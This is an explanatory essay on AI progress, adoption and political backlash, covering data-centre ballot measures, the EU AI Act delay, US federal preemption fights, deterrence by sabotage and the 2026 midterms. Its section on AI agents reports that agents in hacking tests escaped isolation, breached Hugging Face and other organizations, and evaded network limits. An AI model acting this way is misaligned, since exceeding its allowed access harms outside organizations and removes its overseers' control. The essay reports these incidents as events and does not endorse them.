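The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

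In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using a stricter measure that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the newest models may exceed what the test can measure.

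The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every few months, but this doesn't mean that political power grows as quickly. If it did, opponents who needed years to organize would fall far behind. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear measures of success, and nobody is trying to stop the model from finishing them. A general who sends machines to occupy a ministry would face people who lock the doors and cut the electricity. He would also want a success rate far above the 50% that METR uses to measure task length.

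Power is also relative. If a government and its opponents get the same model in the same week, it may help both and leave the balance between them about the same. Time horizons are a reasonable guide to how quickly new abilities appear, but not to who gets to use them or against whom.

### Does slow adoption leave time to respond?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these abilities will take much longer to change society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting those products. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In his example, people begin by making simple apps with the editor and only later change how they work.

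Adoption is often the slowest stage of AI-driven change. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, some researchers expect it to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators change slowly. If so, governments may have time to correct mistakes with the institutions they already have. According to an Aalborg University course on AI policy, a country such as Denmark could then mostly adapt its existing rules.

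American data from 2026 partly support them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, between 50% and 60% were using it. Most adopters made limited use of AI, with 57% using it in three or fewer parts of the business.

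The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the overall share of AI adoption had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate it would take more than two years to double, while time horizons double in about four months. Adoption was growing faster before the Census Bureau changed its method. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, a rate at which it would double in about 16 months.

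Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI at work or at home. But only a quarter of these users used it every day, and recent surveys give conflicting results on whether use at work is still rising.

There is also little sign yet that workers are losing the leverage *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that a third of organizations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, but that large job losses had not appeared in overall employment figures. However, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that national productivity statistics were beginning to show gains from AI. If he is right, employment effects might follow sooner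 than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that a slow start doesn't prove that AI is like earlier technologies, since its effects could be gradual only at first. The objection is logically fair, and a few years of survey data can't settle it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's mind because of a single product. They were writing about people disappointed by GPT-5, but the advice also applies to anyone impressed by a newer model.

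A bigger problem for their argument is that the mechanisms need different amounts of AI adoption. A state can't stop depending on its citizens' work until AI has replaced a large part of it, so slow adoption by ordinary firms is good evidence that this would take a long time. But a coup requires adoption by only one army or police force, so the rate of adoption by ordinary firms would make little difference to it.

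Armies are usually slow to adopt new equipment, but they can move quickly when they feel threatened. Ukraine made very few military drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and more than two million in 2024. This shows that a government can overcome many of the usual delays in a couple of years if it believes its survival is at stake. It doesn't show that soldiers have become unnecessary, since people flew most of the drones. A ruler who fears losing power may also believe his survival is at stake, and he may be able to exempt his own security forces from the rules that slow adoption in hospitals and banks.

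## Ways fast AI-driven change could provoke countermoves

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they chose new limits or requirements in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

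Most of these voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills rather than who will control superintelligent machines. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), an organizer in northern Florida says bills and data centres came up at almost every door he knocked on.

Reactions to AI so far have mostly come from people with a vote, a contract or a lawyer, in countries where elections and courts work. These reactions are evidence of how people respond to AI and to the rules that govern it. They are much weaker evidence about a seizure of power, because anyone who used AI to take over a state would probably try to disable elections and courts first.

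### Who can react, and how soon

| Who reacts | Likely trigger | Means | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | A cost they can see | Local ballot measures, elections | Months for a local measure, up to several years for a national election |
| Workers | Loss of work, or of control over it | Strikes, contract demands | Often until the contract expires |
| Courts | A lawsuit by someone with a legal complaint | Injunctions, damages | Days for an urgent order, years for a final ruling |
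| Legislatures | Public pressure, or an alarming incident | Inquiries, laws | Weeks for an inquiry, months or years for a law |
| Companies | Rules or rivals that threaten their business | Lobbying, campaign money, lawsuits | Days to months |
| Rival states | Fear that another country will dominate them | Export controls, faster development, sabotage | Depends on what their spies find out |

Data centres have become a focus for much wider worries about AI, perhaps because people can oppose them locally without waiting for a national election, which may be years away. Unlike a chatbot, a data centre needs land, water, power and the consent of a town council, so a fight over one can begin as soon as somebody applies for a permit.

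### The votes on data centres

Mother Jones reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the November measures, and that 77% of voters rejected development. The group Data Center Resistance estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That estimate comes from one side of the fight, but even a much smaller gap would suggest that advertising does little to reassure people about a data center next door.

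Published totals differ because people counted different things. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 successful restrictions in November, nearly half of them in Ohio. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives Ballotpedia's full-year figures, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured greater limits.

Some coverage also made the measures sound more alike than they were. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests a wave of bans, but the article counts at least six places that voted to ban construction and halt all planned facilities. Many of the other measures apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, which is roughly what 20,000 American homes use. Some last only 180 days. One of the strictest, passed by voters in a Kansas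 community, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

The votes have mostly pushed data-centre construction elsewhere. A company that can't build in one Ohio town can try the next town or another state. National Law Review notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents if competitors find it harder to build. Companies that built or won approval early could therefore gain from a reaction against their industry.

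### What the polls asked

The 40 results out of 41 are a poor estimate of national opinion, because measures reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized. But surveys also suggest that opposition is broad. A Heatmap survey published in August 2026 found that 75% of the public opposed data centre development in their communities. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centre construction in their communities, and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on power use. In a Pew Research Center survey, six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area.

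These numbers aren't directly comparable. People may dislike the idea of a data centre nearby without wanting a law against it, and polls that don't offer "not sure" as an answer usually show both more opposition and more support.

Worry about AI in general had been growing for longer. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest were equally concerned and excited. These answers measure feelings, which people can have for years without acting on them.

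### Workers, courts and companies

American film and television writers reacted to AI unusually fast. Their contract expired in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and they went on strike. After 148 days they won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI or count its output as a writer's work. The strike limited how studios could use AI, but they kept the right to use it in other ways.

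The writers were lucky that their last three-year contract expired in 2023. If it had expired in 2025, studios might have had two years to build AI into their routines first. Studios also still needed writers, and AI could remove that kind of leverage. If companies use AI mainly to avoid hiring, many of the people who lose out will never have had a job from which to strike.

Courts can act only when somebody sues. In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training AI on books could be legal, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its past conduct. That was quick for a case of this size, but Anthropic had released several newer models in the thirteen months since the suit began.

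Companies use the courts too. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, and the Justice Department also took the state to court. Companies also react to each other, so the industry doesn't push for a single policy. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, wants light regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First put more than $63 million into the 2026 elections and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

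### Why a rival state might attack

A government that fears another country's AI can also respond more violently, by sabotaging it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project.

The argument starts from what a rival would expect if the project succeeded. A country that kept control of a vastly superior AI could overwhelm everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI itself might threaten everyone. Either way, other governments would have a strong reason to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training, then move on to physical attacks on data centres. If every government knew this, none would attempt such a project.

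Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The comparison is loose, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of a strike before a project succeeds.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for this kind of sabotage. The best-known attack destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It delayed the programme but may have made Iran more determined to continue it, and within a few years Iran had many more centrifuges than before.

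Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter countries from pursuing AI projects. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued earlier, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage.

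Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the most advanced projects depend on huge, hot buildings that are hard to hide and on fragile supplies of chips. They add that a country preparing for sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They seem right about delay. An attacker could set back the two or three leading projects without hitting hundreds of sites, though it might have to attack again a year later.

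Knowing when to attack looks harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Spies can count chips and buildings, but they may miss a better algorithm. They may also mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance.

An example with invented numbers shows why such mistakes matter. Suppose a government believes that attacking a rival's project would stop it but start a war, and that being dominated by the rival would be ten times as bad as that war. If it weighs only those two harms, it should attack once it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival is about to win. Even if its estimates are accurate, about nine in ten attacks made near that threshold would hit a rival that was not about to win.

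Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a clearer line, the point at which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. But Anthropic's figures on how much research its models lead suggest that a company could approach that point gradually. An outsider would struggle to tell whether AI was doing 80% of the research or all of it. The policy researcher David Abecassis has also argued that the final stage could take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, any attack by rivals would have to come well before a company reached the line.

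They also say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, and the inspections and regular talks they propose could reduce the dangers. But a standing threat of attack gives each side a reason to hide and scatter its computers, which makes inspection harder. Mazarr would prefer that both countries promise not to attack and make themselves less vulnerable. He expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war.

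Rivals can also respond by speeding up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate the usual case for racing with scores. A country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Each country then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, although both would score higher if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these scores because a race also raises the risk of disaster for the winner. They also argue that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so the country may provoke the threat it fears.

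So far, the American and Chinese governments have fought over chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, then agreed in December 2025 to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell one powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. By November 2026, members of both parties in Congress were trying to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Restricting chip sales is much less aggressive than bombing data centres, but a country cut off from chips might see it as an attempt at dominance.

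### Europe tightens its rules, then delays them

We can learn more about what countermoves do from real sequences than from any list of who might react. For each countermove, we can ask whether it *reversed* the earlier step, *deflected* it toward a different result, or *hardened* it by making it stronger or more difficult to undo. We also need to know whether the earlier step caused the countermove or merely came before it.

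The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft that hardly considered general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for companies that develop such models. Legislators openly discussed ChatGPT as a reason for the change, which is good evidence that fast progress in AI made the law stricter before it passed.

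The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies had until 2 August 2026 to meet most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, and a further year for AI in products like medical devices. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused within days, then proposed a delay in November as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules.

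According to the National Law Review, the AI part of the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first big deadline. The change moved the two dates to 2 December 2027, about five years after ChatGPT's release, and 2 August 2028.

The delay deflected the Act rather than reversing it, because the duties remain in law. The effect of the companies' campaign is less clear. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which would have been a problem even without lobbying. But the companies got most of the time they had asked for, and they now have longer to ask for weaker rules.

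Although the Omnibus was partly a retreat, it strengthened the Act in one respect by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. In January, sexualized pictures of real people that users had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused an outcry. This probably helped the bans pass, although campaigners had wanted something similar for years.

### Washington against the states

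On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This was a clear reversal, and the evidence that it was a reaction to the order is unusually good, because opponents had promised the repeal in advance. Like the rule on family-planning money, the order was very easy to revoke.

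States had begun regulating AI before Biden's order was revoked. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's count that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131 in 2025. The revocation may have encouraged some of these bills, but the spread of AI was probably enough to prompt them.

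These laws provoked a countermove in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that companies couldn't follow fifty sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Its opponents included Republican governors who wanted to keep their states' powers, so the ban had alarmed people who weren't especially worried about AI.

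Republicans in Congress tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When they failed, Trump signed an order on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress's failure to pass a statute shifted the campaign to suing and pressuring individual states.

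The pressure sometimes worked. In Utah, a Republican legislator named Doug Fiefia proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate to oppose it, which very likely contributed to the bill's failure there. But in June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

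Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits. Federal pressure may have mattered, but the state had already postponed the original law, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed it. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law even though the industry had asked him to veto it.

Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress became narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft of 4 June that would limit preemption (federal law overriding state law) to three years. Twelve days later, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

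On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers of the largest models for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The states' resistance may have caused the narrowing, but the sponsors also needed votes from both parties, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

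### When AI agents broke into other systems

By then, a separate chain of events had begun. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to stay isolated but broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

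These are the main political steps that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | Deflected development, which slowed and then resumed | Fairly good: OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules after the attack |
| About 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Added pressure but changed no rules | Strong: the inquiry is about the attack |
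| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress | Deflected development slightly, through promises to admit outside evaluators | Moderate: he was also worried about AI speeding up AI research |
| By 14 September | Trump rejects new guardrails | Hardened existing federal policy | Weak: it followed the calls for restraint by two days |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training of its most capable models | Reversed development for the time being | Strong: OpenAI linked it to an agent that evaded network limits on 20 September |
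| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Deflected demands for binding rules | Weak: it followed them, and no document shows the motive |

The companies could act within days or weeks because they didn't have to persuade a legislature. They could change their minds just as quickly. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.

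The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but nobody can enforce it in court. Still, two weeks earlier Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. He may have changed his mind a little, or he may have wanted to head off a stricter law. The companies also had reason to want to avoid a stricter law, although OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September.

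On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into the AI industry. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it, even though the dates alone make the inquiry look like a response to the attack.

### The November elections

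The dispute over state laws, the incidents and the anger about data centres were all issues in the midterm elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. Brown's advertisements called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers," and Brown beat him by 50% to 45.1%. Hinojosa called for an immediate moratorium on data centres and unseated the governor.

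An NBC exit poll seems to support this. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In the same poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But the 56% figure covers AI and data centres together, and a voter can call many things a major factor. It also doesn't show how many people would have voted differently.

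The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterms, and Democrats made gains in 2026 even in strongly Republican states. AI may have added to their victory, but they would probably have won the House without it. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare districts where candidates campaigned on AI with similar districts where they didn't. The local measures are better evidence of a backlash, since people voted directly on data centres.

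Campaign spending had mixed results. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Those groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

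The industry did better when fewer people were paying attention. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First had spent $15 million to help him, so spending alone can't explain his loss. The law is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

On 19 November, Trahan released a plan to change the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause so that it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose and audit the use of AI to build new AI. If Congress passed it, a campaign that began as an attempt to stop state regulation would end with a national minimum. The election is a plausible cause of the change, since Trahan's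 party will control the House from January and she needs less Republican support there.

She would still need some Republicans to make it law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats' new majorities let them block a federal ban on state laws and summon executives to hearings, but they can't impose binding rules alone. The states may act sooner, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

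The industry's opponents will also have to keep defending what they won. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the industry, has promised to oppose the candidates Leading the Future supports.
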